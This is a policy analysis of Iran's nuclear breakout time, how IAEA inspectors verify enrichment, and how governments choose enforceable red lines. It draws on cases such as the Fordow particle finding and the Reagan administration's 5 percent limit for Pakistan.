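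Heinonen divided the time into detecting a breakout and acting on it. If Iran did not try to hide the breakout, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to conceal it, inspectors might have to rely on dust samples from the plants. Laboratories would need at least two months to analyze a first set and another month for a second. Heinonen thought this would leave only three or four months to respond.

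Two limits did most to produce the one-year breakout time. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and for 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. That stock was about a quarter of the 3.67 percent gas needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to make most of the bomb's material from natural uranium. At Heinonen's rates, 5,060 centrifuges would take almost exactly a year to do 5,000 SWU. The real estimates also had to account for the possibility that Iran would use its small stock and reinstall centrifuges it had removed.

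The 12-month figure that politicians defended and attacked depended on which centrifuges Iran would take out of storage. Albright and Burkhard calculated 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, as the US Energy Department assumed. But Iran also had about 1,000 more powerful IR-2m centrifuges in storage, and if it reinstalled those too, the time fell to seven or eight months. They write that American and French officials admitted the IR-1-only assumption to one of them in private, while the deal's supporters stressed the 12 months in public. Even seven months was more than double the earlier figure, so the limits had a large effect under either assumption.

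The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that the relevant limits would have begun to expire in January 2026. American officials said that even a full return to the agreement would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* gives Iran's experience with 60 percent enrichment as a second reason. Iran's engineers would keep this knowledge even if Iran diluted its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges.

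### The estimates from 2012 to 2025

Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) put breakout time at less than six months throughout the previous four years. In October 2013, Albright's institute estimated it at 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, as the International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported. Iran gave up that stock under an interim deal the next month, and the estimate rose to about two months. John Kerry, then secretary of state, gave the Senate the same figure.

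Breakout time jumped to a year in 2016, then began to fall again in 2019, when Iran started to exceed the agreement's limits. By the end of 2024, experts estimated it at as little as 10 days, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*. The official American estimate before the June 2025 attacks was "probably less than one week", according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record*.

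| Date | Time to one bomb's worth of material | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | under 6 months | Crisis Group |
| October 2013 | 1.0 to 1.6 months | Albright's institute |
| 2014 | about 2 months | John Kerry; Albright's institute |
| January 2016 | 12 months | US government |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | about 6 months | Israeli assessment, leaked |
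| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | US State Department |
| June 2022 | zero | Albright and Burkhard |
| December 2024 | as little as 10 days | experts cited by The Iran Primer |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, got "zero" by changing the target from weapons-grade uranium to uranium at 60 percent, which a crude bomb can use. Iran had 43.1 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, containing about 25.9 kilograms of U-235, just over a significant quantity. By their usual definition, which requires weapons-grade uranium, Iran still needed a few weeks using only a few of its advanced cascades. The State Department was using the usual definition when it said a week. Iran's stockpile grew between June 2022 and December 2024, although the table might give the impression that its position eased.

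Lincy and Milhollin published a full calculation on 11 June 2025, just before Israel attacked. They put the capacity of Iran's two main enrichment plants at about 47,000 SWU a year, or 130 a day. Turning 60 percent uranium into the 20 kilograms they allowed for one weapon would take 96 SWU, or less than a day. Five weapons would take 480 SWU, or under four days, which they rounded up to "about one week". They stressed that this was a theoretical minimum and that Iran would probably have needed longer.

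Iran's enrichment capacity had grown to about five times that of Heinonen's 9,000 working machines in 2015. The work left to do on its best material had fallen by a factor of more than ten, because it now had uranium enriched to 60 percent instead of 3.5 percent. The stockpile therefore contributed more than the new centrifuges to cutting breakout time to days.

### What the number leaves out

Breakout time measures a state's capability, but critics have long complained that politicians read it as a measure of intent. As Crisis Group pointed out, Iran's breakout time was under six months for years before the 2015 agreement, and Iran did not rush for a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons in the same statement that put its breakout time at less than a week. This history is good evidence against the idea that a short breakout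 time makes a state break out. It is weaker evidence that a short breakout time is safe, because fear of an attack may have held Iran back.

The measure also stops at the material. Estimates of the time needed to build the weapon vary enormously:

- In 2015, US intelligence agencies thought weaponisation would take a year. Iran could do that work while it was enriching, so the total was also about a year.
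- The Israeli assessment of 2020, which the Arms Control Association describes, gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.
- General Mark Milley, then the senior American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that a weapon would take "several months", and did not explain his assumptions.
- Before the 2025 war, US intelligence allowed at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could make a crude device in 15 days, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

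An exchange in January 2025 shows why such gaps arise. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used China's first bomb to argue that Iran might need only three to five weeks to build a bomb once it had the uranium. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, replied that China, unlike Iran, had every other component ready. They estimated that Iran would need about six months to build a crude weapon, counting from the decision to build one. Their objection to the comparison seems right, although nobody outside Iran could be sure which components it had.

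A third complaint is that nobody would break out for a single untested bomb. A state that wanted to test one and keep one would need twice the material. The number of weapons assumed made a large difference in 2022, when Albright and Burkhard thought Iran could have material for two weapons within a month but would need six months for five. It mattered much less by June 2025, when Iran was about a week away from having enough for five.

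Leaving out secret plants is more serious. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American estimate of a year covered only declared sites, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Lincy and Milhollin write that no country has ever rushed to make weapons using material and plants under inspection. They calculated that 3,000 IR-2m machines, in a space twice the size of a hockey rink, could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in four months. If Iran moved some of its uranium already enriched to 20 or 60 percent to such a site, it would need only days or weeks.

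Estimates for secret plants are also much less certain. In 2013, Albright's institute estimated that breakout at a covert site with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, fed with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, would take 2.2 months if each centrifuge did 5 SWU a year and 4.5 months if each did 3. Outsiders then knew too little about the IR-2m to tell which output figure was right. Calculations based on the IR-1 were much more reliable, because the IAEA had reported on its performance for years and the United States reportedly ran its own IR-1s to check.

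### The case for using it anyway

Supporters of breakout time like it because it needs few inputs, most of which come from IAEA reports. Albright and Stricker argued that it let negotiators compare very different proposals, such as more centrifuges with a smaller stockpile versus fewer with a larger one. A State Department official described it to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. It was also unclassified, so Congress could discuss it openly.

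Counting only the time needed to produce the material makes good practical sense. Work on the weapon is so hard to detect that Albright and Burkhard thought the best strategy was to keep Iran from ever accumulating the uranium. Estimates of weaponisation time give their view some support, because they ranged from a few weeks to two years, while analysts in 2025 disagreed about breakout time by only days.

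Breakout time is mainly useful for comparison with the time needed to respond, but experts disagreed about how long a response would take. Albright and Stricker thought few responses, even military ones, could be organised in less than six to 12 months. Crisis Group thought the United States could launch air strikes in days, so it made little practical difference whether breakout took six, 12 or 24 months. They seem to have had different responses in mind. Building a coalition for sanctions may well take most of a year, but a government that already has forces in the region and is willing to use them needs little more than the time to detect a breakout and decide to act.

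By 2025, the official estimate of breakout time was shorter than the two weeks Heinonen had allowed for detecting an open breakout in the worst case. Albright and Burkhard thought inspectors would notice diverted uranium within a few weeks at worst, and perhaps the same day. If detection took weeks, Iran could have had its weapons-grade uranium before anyone knew, and the only time left to act would have been while it built the bomb.

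Breakout time makes a poor red line. In 2019, the Trump administration began to treat any fall below one year as unacceptable. Nephew objected that Iran would need to know when it was about to cross the line, and that the two governments would probably calculate the figure differently. The earlier dispute over whether breakout time was two months or 18 supports this objection. A kilogram limit or an enrichment level avoids the problem because both sides can read it off the same instruments. A government can privately use breakout time to decide how much uranium is too much, then announce that amount as its red line.

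### When "breakout" includes building the bomb

"Breakout" has never had a single fixed meaning. The Iranian website used it for the whole process of making a weapon, and so estimated three years. News reports have made the opposite mistake and applied the short estimate to a finished weapon. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that Iran could produce "a nuclear warhead" in one to two weeks, which was the official estimate for the uranium alone.

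The confusion grew after the attacks of June 2025, when articles began to say that Iran was nine months to a year away. That figure covers both making the uranium and building the bomb. It comes from a Reuters story of 4 May 2026, which the Miami Herald ran as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Reuters attributed it to unnamed people familiar with American intelligence, who said that before the June 2025 war the equivalent figure was three to six months.

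On a like-for-like comparison, the bombing made the path to a bomb two or three times longer. Comparing the estimate of nine months to a year with the old "less than one week" would make it seem some forty or fifty times longer. The sources also said that two months of further war in 2026 had not changed the estimate. In August, experts quoted in *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, still put a bomb less than a year away.

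Estimates for the uranium alone vary much more. After the June 2025 strikes, CSIS described two scenarios. If Iran could still reach its whole stockpile, it might need one to three months to produce enough uranium for one weapon. Nearly all of that time would go to installing centrifuges from storage, since the enrichment itself would take only five to 10 days. If the uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent was destroyed or out of reach, Iran might need six to 12 months or more. This second range is almost the same as the figure Reuters reported, but the CSIS range does not include the time to build the weapon. In February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, The Washington Times reported.

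Other official and expert sources have stopped giving a number. Lieutenant General Adams, in his 2026 witness statement for the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave no new estimate to replace the previous year's "less than one week". Iran Watch, which had published Lincy and Milhollin's calculation, called the new breakout time "impossible to predict" and switched to scenarios for secret sites of different sizes. The formula has not changed since 2015, but nobody outside Iran can now say how many centrifuges the country has or how much of its enriched uranium it can reach.

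## Who supplies the numbers: inspection and what happens when it stops

A threat tied to a number works better when neither side controls who measures it. If Israel's intelligence service were the only body measuring Iran's uranium, Iran could stop at 60 percent but couldn't prove it, and an Israeli announcement that Iran had reached 90 percent would look to many governments like a pretext. The IAEA has been the independent inspector for Iran. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to declare its nuclear material and answer the agency's questions, and both Iran and its opponents argue their case before the agency's board.

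### From Iran's declaration to a published figure

Iran first declares how much uranium each plant holds and how it has connected the centrifuges, and inspectors then check both. They verify a plant's whole inventory once a year and make shorter visits in between, some with as little as two hours' notice.

Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them and measure the radiation from the uranium inside. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the error of on-site radiation measurements at 1 to 10 percent. For a more exact answer, inspectors send a small sample of the gas to a laboratory, which reduces the error to between 0.1 and 1 percent. If every measurement of Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent were wrong by 10 percent in the same direction, the error would be 44 kilograms, slightly more than the 42 needed to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade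 uranium. At 1 percent, it would be about 4 kilograms.

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on each visit. Once they have checked a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras film the area while they are away. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". A broken seal or a blank recording does not prove that uranium is missing. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, only a new measurement of the material can settle that conclusively.

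Weighing and sampling cover only the material that Iran presents. To look for other material, inspectors wipe equipment and walls with cotton cloths, because handling uranium leaves specks that cleaning does not remove. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) reports that the agency's laboratory in Austria can detect less than a trillionth of a gram and measure the enrichment of a single particle. The laboratory removes the names of the country and site from each sample before sending it to other laboratories in its network, including Russian and American ones. It also slips in control samples to test their accuracy. These precautions make it hard for either side to dismiss a result as fabricated by the other.

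Every three months the IAEA reports Iran's uranium stock by enrichment level. The figures below are in kilograms of uranium held as gas and come from two 2023 reports, both titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued on 28 February and 31 May.

| Enrichment | 12 February 2023 | 13 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1,555.3 | 2,459.6 | +904.3 |
| Up to 5% | 1,324.5 | 1,340.2 | +15.7 |
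| Up to 20% | 434.7 | 470.9 | +36.2 |
| Up to 60% | 87.5 | 114.1 | +26.6 |

The total grew by almost a ton, but most of the increase was barely enriched. The 26.6 kilograms added at 60 percent enrichment mattered far more, since they were nearly two thirds of the feed for one bomb. The totals were less precise than their decimals imply. Inspectors could weigh uranium only after it left the centrifuges, so a small part of each total was Iran's estimate. That spring, Iran estimated that one plant had produced 16.6 kilograms of gas at 60 percent, and inspectors then measured 17.8.

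### The particles at Fordow

In November 2022, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow, a plant under a mountain, in two linked cascades of 166 advanced centrifuges each. On 16 January 2023, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day, Iran changed how they were linked without telling the IAEA. The final product now came out of a cascade with modified pipework, which made that cascade easier to rearrange. Inspectors found the change when they returned unannounced on 21 January, and the IAEA reported it on 1 February.

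The next day inspectors swiped the point where the product leaves the cascades. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since Iran relinked the cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Iran relinks the cascades after an inspection | 0 |
| 21 January | Inspectors discover the change | 5 |
| 22 January | Inspectors take swipe samples | 6 |
| 1 February | The agency reports the change to its board | 16 |
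| 20 February | Iran writes to explain the particles | 35 |
| 26 February | Inspectors sample the product cylinder | 41 |
| 28 February | The agency reports the particles and the cylinder result | 43 |
| 30 March | The agency tells Iran it has no further questions for now | 73 |

Details of the finding had circulated for about a week before the agency reported it, according to Ynetnews' *Uranium particles enriched to near weapons-grade found in Iran, UN report confirms*. In its letter, Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels", which it said might have occurred when it started up the process in November or while changing a feed cylinder. FDD (2023), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, thought an accident unlikely and suspected that Iran had been experimenting with higher enrichment without keeping the product.

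The agency could test part of this. A single cylinder had collected all of Fordow's 60 percent product since November, about 19 kilograms of gas by mid-February, and a sample from it showed enrichment no higher than 60 percent. By a rough calculation, mixing in half a kilogram at 84 percent would have raised the cylinder's average by about 0.6 of a percentage point, which is near the smallest difference that the less precise laboratory methods can detect. A few hundred grams could therefore have gone undetected, little more than 1 percent of the amount needed for a bomb. The sample also could not rule out a second, hidden cylinder. To check for one, the agency relied on Iran's operating data, its own records and the yearly inventory check, which it carried out in late April and early May and was still evaluating at the end of May.

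In its letter of 30 March, the agency judged Iran's information "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. It also found no sign that Iran had collected material above 60 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), Albright's group, complained that the agency had given no details of its findings. The complaint is reasonable, because "not inconsistent" means only that an accident would fit the evidence, and a brief experiment might too. The agency had much better evidence about how much uranium Iran had made above 60 percent than about why.

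The case also exposed an ambiguity in percentage lines. A government that had threatened war over any enrichment above 60 percent would have had to decide whether a few specks counted. The swipes showed the highest level the machines had reached, at least briefly, while the cylinder showed the average level of what Iran had kept. A threat based on the average is harder to trigger by accident, but it lets Iran practise enriching above the line.

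### Detection has to fit inside the breakout time

A red line at 90 percent enrichment can work only if the wait for the next inspection, the laboratory work, the decision and the attack together take less time than the breakout.

The gap between inspections at Fordow was five days. Laboratories took at most 29 days to analyse the swipes, since Iran was already responding to the result on 20 February. The cylinder result took at most two days. The year before, American officials had estimated breakout time at as little as a week, so swipes alone could have confirmed enrichment to 90 percent only after Iran had finished. Swipes also cannot date an event precisely. If Iran's explanation is right, the particles may have been there since November, two months before anyone collected them.

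The agency cited the episode as proof that it could "detect and report in a timely manner" changes at Iranian plants. That is fair for the relinked cascades, which inspectors noticed within days, but less convincing for the particles. Iran had also made its change just after inspectors left, which gave it the longest possible head start, whether or not it planned this.

A government that had to act quickly would therefore have to rely on faster signs, such as altered pipework, a broken seal or inspectors being turned away. These arrive within hours or days but are harder to interpret. The relinked cascades at Fordow were still being used to make 60 percent uranium, so a government that bombed the plant on 21 January would have punished Iran for crossing a line that, on the agency's later evidence, it had not crossed in any quantity. Waiting for laboratory results avoids that mistake, but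 by then it may be too late for an attack to help.

The IAEA plans inspections around "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The agency estimates this at one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to 12 months for uranium enriched below 20 percent, so crossing 20 percent cuts the time for noticing a theft from months to weeks. This standard is meant to ensure only that inspectors would notice before the parts were ready, and it reserves no time for anyone to respond.

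### How the common figures disappeared

Iran began to restrict monitoring in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared nuclear plants, and stopped sharing recordings from the cameras and monitors installed under the JCPOA. The equipment kept recording, on the understanding that the agency might recover the data later. In June 2022 Iran had the agency remove the equipment, including 27 cameras and a device that continuously measured enrichment at Natanz.

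Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and weigh the uranium, so the 20 and 60 percent figures remained usable. But they lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made. In February 2023 the agency wrote that it could not rule out, even if Iran returned fully to the agreement, that Iran had made many more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. This weakened any estimate of how fast Iran could enrich uranium at a secret plant. In May 2023 the agency put some cameras back in workshops at Isfahan that made centrifuge parts, but it still had no agreement with Iran on access to the recordings.

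The bombing of June 2025 ended access to the enrichment plants as well, and since then no inspector has verified any of the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. If inspectors return and find less than 440 kilograms, they will have to work out whether bombs destroyed the rest, rubble buried it or Iran moved it.

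Isfahan also holds the plant about which least is known. Iran declared a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters, the agency still did not know where the plant was or what it held, though diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network. Iran told the agency in early 2026 that the June attacks had affected the plant. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) points out that nobody can check this claim without going there.

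### Iran's reason and the Western reply

Iran says inspections cannot resume while it expects another attack. It told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, particularly against Iranian nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. Russia and China backed Iran at the agency's board, where the three governments asked for an end to attacks and threats and for credible guarantees against new ones.

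Iran's mission in Vienna also complained that it had no assurance that data given to inspectors would not be used to guide future strikes. It objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The maximum reward was roughly twice the €9.8 million a year that the agency estimated in early 2023 for all its extra monitoring under the JCPOA.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19 November that a safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally suspended" (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). They noted that inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power plant since February, and that Grossi had repeatedly confirmed there was no technical obstacle to returning to the bombed sites. The agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

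The four governments have the stronger legal case, since Iran says it is still bound by the agreement and nobody has pointed to a clause that lets it pause inspections under threat. But their reply does not address Iran's incentives. An accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets. Iran also has a less creditable reason to keep inspectors out, because a stock that nobody can locate is harder to bomb and gives Iran more leverage in negotiations. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters, and ending the threats would be one way to find out.

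Inspections can recover after a bombing. The agency began taking swipe samples in the 1990s at a wrecked Iraqi plant, where cotton cloths picked up uranium at every level from depleted to highly enriched. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had ordered it to let inspectors in. Iran has not accepted such terms.

### Enforcing a line without being able to see it

An attack to enforce a red line can destroy the means of telling how close the other side is to crossing it. Bombs bury the uranium and plants that inspectors used to check, and the attacked government has less reason to let inspectors back in. A threat also needs an assurance that compliance will prevent an attack, and inspection supported that assurance by giving Iran a way to prove it was enriching uranium to below 90 percent. Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran's leaders have reason to doubt that such proof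 would protect them.

The June strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, so it is less urgent to detect an attempt within days. But nobody can measure the delay well without the figures that inspectors used to supply.

Threats now have to be based on what satellites and spies can detect. The Arms Control Association was able to judge from satellite images that Natanz and Fordow were not running, and in March 2026 it found no evidence that Iran was trying to dig out the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Digging at the Isfahan tunnels could serve as a new marker, since it would be visible from above. But Iran might also dig to repair or secure the site, and satellites cannot measure the enrichment level of uranium stored underground.

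## Four tests for a proposed red line

A government could draw a red line at digging at Isfahan, an enrichment level, a weight of uranium, the expulsion of inspectors or a nuclear test. The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller drew on Schelling's work to develop four tests for comparing such choices, and Brewer and Miller applied them to Iran in 2021. A good line is salient, precise, verifiable and complete. If it fails one of these tests, the rival can advance without incurring the penalty.

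A line that does not stand out, such as a stock of 240 kilograms of uranium, invites salami slicing, in which a rival advances in small steps. If the line is imprecise, the rival can move into the grey area and argue about definitions. Even a percentage can be imprecise, as the specks of uranium enriched to 84 percent found at Fordow showed.

If nobody can verify the line, the rival can cross it secretly and deny it. If the line is incomplete, meaning that the rival can reach its goal without crossing it, the rival will do that instead. When Israel's line was 90 percent enrichment, Iran could advance in two ways without crossing it. JINSA observed in 2024 that Iran could accumulate more uranium at 5, 20 and 60 percent with little risk of attack, although going higher would be dangerous. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, concludes that Iran's leaders also quietly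 advanced their work on the weapon that year.

Brewer and Miller add a fifth question, whether the advance is worth threatening force to prevent. The four tests cover how easily a rival could evade the line, but not whether the government that drew it cares enough to act.

### Does salience work between adversaries?

The case for salient lines rests partly on experiments, and later ones give weaker support than Schelling's did. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had players choose between two labelled options, one more famous than the other. One game, described in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student and to pick either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building. Both players gained only if they picked the same one. Players often used the labels to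 match when their payoffs were equal, but the labels lost much of their effect when the two players' payoffs differed even minutely, and many pairs failed to match.

This is a problem for the theory because Schelling's conjecture, as *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes it, covers cases in which the need to coordinate matters more than the players' separate interests. Games with only a tiny difference in payoffs should clearly be among them. Schelling's own game with the letters A, B and C had unequal prizes and still produced a lot of agreement, but he had only a few dozen players.

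The threat of a destructive war may help governments agree in some cases but not in others. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested a small version of this idea by varying the amount of money at stake in a game. Larger stakes made players more likely to match each other's choices when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

The players in these games chose once, at the same moment and without talking, whereas governments announce their red lines and watch each other for years. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 experiment by Isoni and colleagues that is somewhat closer to how red lines work. Two players bargained through a computer over disks on a board, and if neither gave up a disk that both had claimed, both ended with nothing. The disks' positions did not matter under the rules, but they still seemed to lead players to take the ones on their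 own side.

The experiments suggest that salience alone will rarely hold a rival back when stopping means giving something up. They do not show that salient lines fail between enemies, because a government that draws a red line also threatens to punish its rival for crossing it, which changes what the rival stands to gain.

### Seven possible lines

The table applies the four tests to seven lines that a government might draw.

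| Line | Salient? | Precise? | Verifiable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching above 5% | Fairly: the usual ceiling for power-reactor fuel | Yes | Yes, at declared plants | Yes for a uranium bomb, but not for plutonium |
| A fixed stock of 20% uranium | No: one weight looks much like the next | Yes, if the threat specifies the weight and chemical form | Yes, at declared plants | No: a state can break out from a large stock at 5% |
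| Enriching to 90% | Yes: known everywhere as "weapons-grade" | Mostly: traces and averages can differ | Yes, at declared plants, but perhaps too late | Mostly: a crude bomb can use 60% |
| Weaponisation work | Partly: different in kind from making fuel, but consists of many small steps | No: governments have no agreed definition | No: small teams can work in ordinary buildings | Yes: every bomb requires it |
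| An assembled weapon | Yes | Mostly: a state can keep finished parts separate | No | Barely: finished parts are almost as useful |
| Expelling inspectors | Yes, if they all leave at once | Yes for expulsion, no for partial restrictions | Yes, immediately | No: a state can use secret plants |
| A nuclear test | Yes | Mostly: a state can call the test peaceful or leave out the nuclear material | Yes, from abroad | No: a state can build weapons without testing them |

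No line passes every test, and fixing one weakness often creates another. "No nuclear weapon" covers nearly everything the government making the threat fears, but nobody can check it. If the government replaces it with a limit in kilograms, inspectors can check the limit, but the rival can find other routes to a bomb.

The fifth question adds a problem of timing. A line drawn early in the programme leaves plenty of time to act, but it means threatening war over something other countries do legally. Far more people would accept going to war over a nuclear test, but by then the rival may have a second bomb.

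On the four tests alone, 5 percent does best. Its only serious gap is plutonium, which a second line can cover. The United States tried this combination on Pakistan in the 1980s.

### Pakistan and the 5 percent line

In December 1982 President Ronald Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, which nuclear activities would end American aid. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a memorandum by Kenneth Adelman, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lists them. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess used reactor fuel outside safeguards, which would have given it plutonium. The list did not mention uranium enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb.

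By the summer of 1984, American intelligence agencies expected Pakistan's enrichment plant to give the country the means to build a nuclear device. The CIA also warned that India might attack Pakistan to prevent this. President Zia had recently told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich above 5 percent, and officials in Washington wanted that promise in writing, along with a warning against breaking it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) contains declassified records of their argument over the wording. The Pentagon preferred to say that crossing the line would have "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted an explicit threat to end aid. Adelman told Reagan that anything vaguer risked "misleading Zia to expect that our assistance will continue".

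Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September that enrichment above 5 percent "would have the same significance" as the activities they had discussed in 1982, and the same implications for the security relationship. He did not say that aid would end, so Zia had to infer the penalty from earlier warnings. The draft talking points for the ambassador who would deliver the letter contained no penalty either. They included a promise of continued support in the "common effort" in Afghanistan, where Pakistan was passing American aid to fighters resisting the Soviet army.

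Zia replied on 7 November. He denied any intention of making a bomb and did not mention 5 percent. Two weeks later, a White House memorandum and a handwritten note on it both gave the limit as 3 percent. This mistake suggests that even the government that had set the limit did not remember it clearly.

Some officials wanted to send a tough reply and delay sending Sidewinder air-defence missiles to Pakistan. Instead, on 5 March 1985, the administration notified Congress that it planned to supply 500. That August, Congress passed a law to cut aid to countries that illegally obtained nuclear technology from the United States, but the law let the president waive the penalty.

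In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Pakistan had broken its pledge and now had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one nuclear device. When American officials showed Zia the evidence, he denied it. Adelman complained that the United States had done nothing but "jawbone", and he predicted that Zia would give way if the threat carried real consequences. He recommended halting action on military sales until the end of a policy review that September.

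A real cut-off was unlikely. In the same memorandum, Adelman assumed that Washington would not want to end aid, because this would damage its interests in Afghanistan, and he admitted that the United States might have to back down if Zia refused to yield. CIA analysts had written the previous September that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and step up work on the bomb.

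So aid continued. Clearer wording might have helped, but Zia already had good reason to doubt American threats. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan in December 1982 that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", yet the United States kept sending military aid.

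The 5 percent line did fairly well on the four tests. Pakistan could not make a uranium bomb without crossing it, and American intelligence noticed when it did. The line failed because the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan more than it wanted the limit. The penalty was only a loss of aid, and a threat to go to war over uranium at 6 percent would have been even harder to believe.

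### Why a nuclear test comes too late

A nuclear explosion is unlike any earlier step in a weapons programme. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) calls it the best general measure of whether a state has become a nuclear power. The paper adds that the worldwide sensors built to support the nuclear test ban treaty make it practically impossible to test in secret.

Governments can still argue to some extent about what counts as a nuclear test. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Pakistan carried out 24 "cold tests" between 1983 and 1994, by JINSA's count. A cold test tries out the device without the fissile material, so it produces no nuclear explosion. A government that made testing its red line would have to say whether cold tests crossed it.

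The larger weakness is completeness, because several states have acquired the bomb, or come very close, without testing. Levite and Dalton (2026) write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that by 1968 American intelligence thought Israel could assemble nuclear weapons just by connecting the "last wires". Israel has never declared that it has them, and most analysts assume it built its arsenal without an open test.

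In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. The pressure prevented the test, but South Africa secretly built a handful of weapons.

Pakistan had enough material for a device by 1986 but did not test until 1998. In the early 1990s it reportedly made weapons but stored the nuclear cores, warheads and missiles separately. It could stay within hours or days of an assembled bomb without crossing a red line set at either assembly or testing.

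A nuclear test can also come years before an arsenal. India tested a device in 1974, but Levite and Dalton think it did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. A government that treated the test as proof of an arsenal would have been at least a decade early.

Lebovic also objects to waiting for a test because Iran could first stockpile uranium, make several crude devices and hide them in different places. An attacker would then have to find many more targets than if it had struck the enrichment plants earlier, and could not be sure it had destroyed every weapon.

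### "No weapon" or "no weapons capability"

Obama and Netanyahu disagreed over how much of this risk to accept. In September 2012 Obama said that the United States would not accept Iran "having a nuclear weapon". Netanyahu and many American politicians wanted to deny Iran even a "nuclear weapons capability", which people usually took to mean enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, adopted this wording that year, and in December 74 senators signed a letter supporting it. Israeli officials chose an even earlier point, a stock of 240 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, from which Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one or two months.

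The dispute depended on whether Iran would test a bomb before relying on it. Former defence secretary Robert Gates explained the danger of waiting by asking, if Iran stopped just short of building a weapon, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" But he and others thought preparations for a test would be hard to hide.

Hymans and Gratias preferred Obama's line because they expected Iran to test a nuclear weapon. They pointed out that India, Pakistan and North Korea had all tested theirs, and that a secret bomb deters nobody. They also compiled the first record of Iran's missile tests and found that it consistently tested new missiles before putting them into service. They thought Israel's political situation was too different from Iran's for Iran to follow its example and leave its arsenal untested.

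This evidence gives more support to the claim that Iran would eventually test than to the claim that it would test before it had a usable weapon. A red line depends on the second claim, but Pakistan had the material for at least 12 years before it tested. The missile record is also a weak guide, because Iran could test missiles with little risk of an attack, whereas preparing for a nuclear test might well have provoked one.

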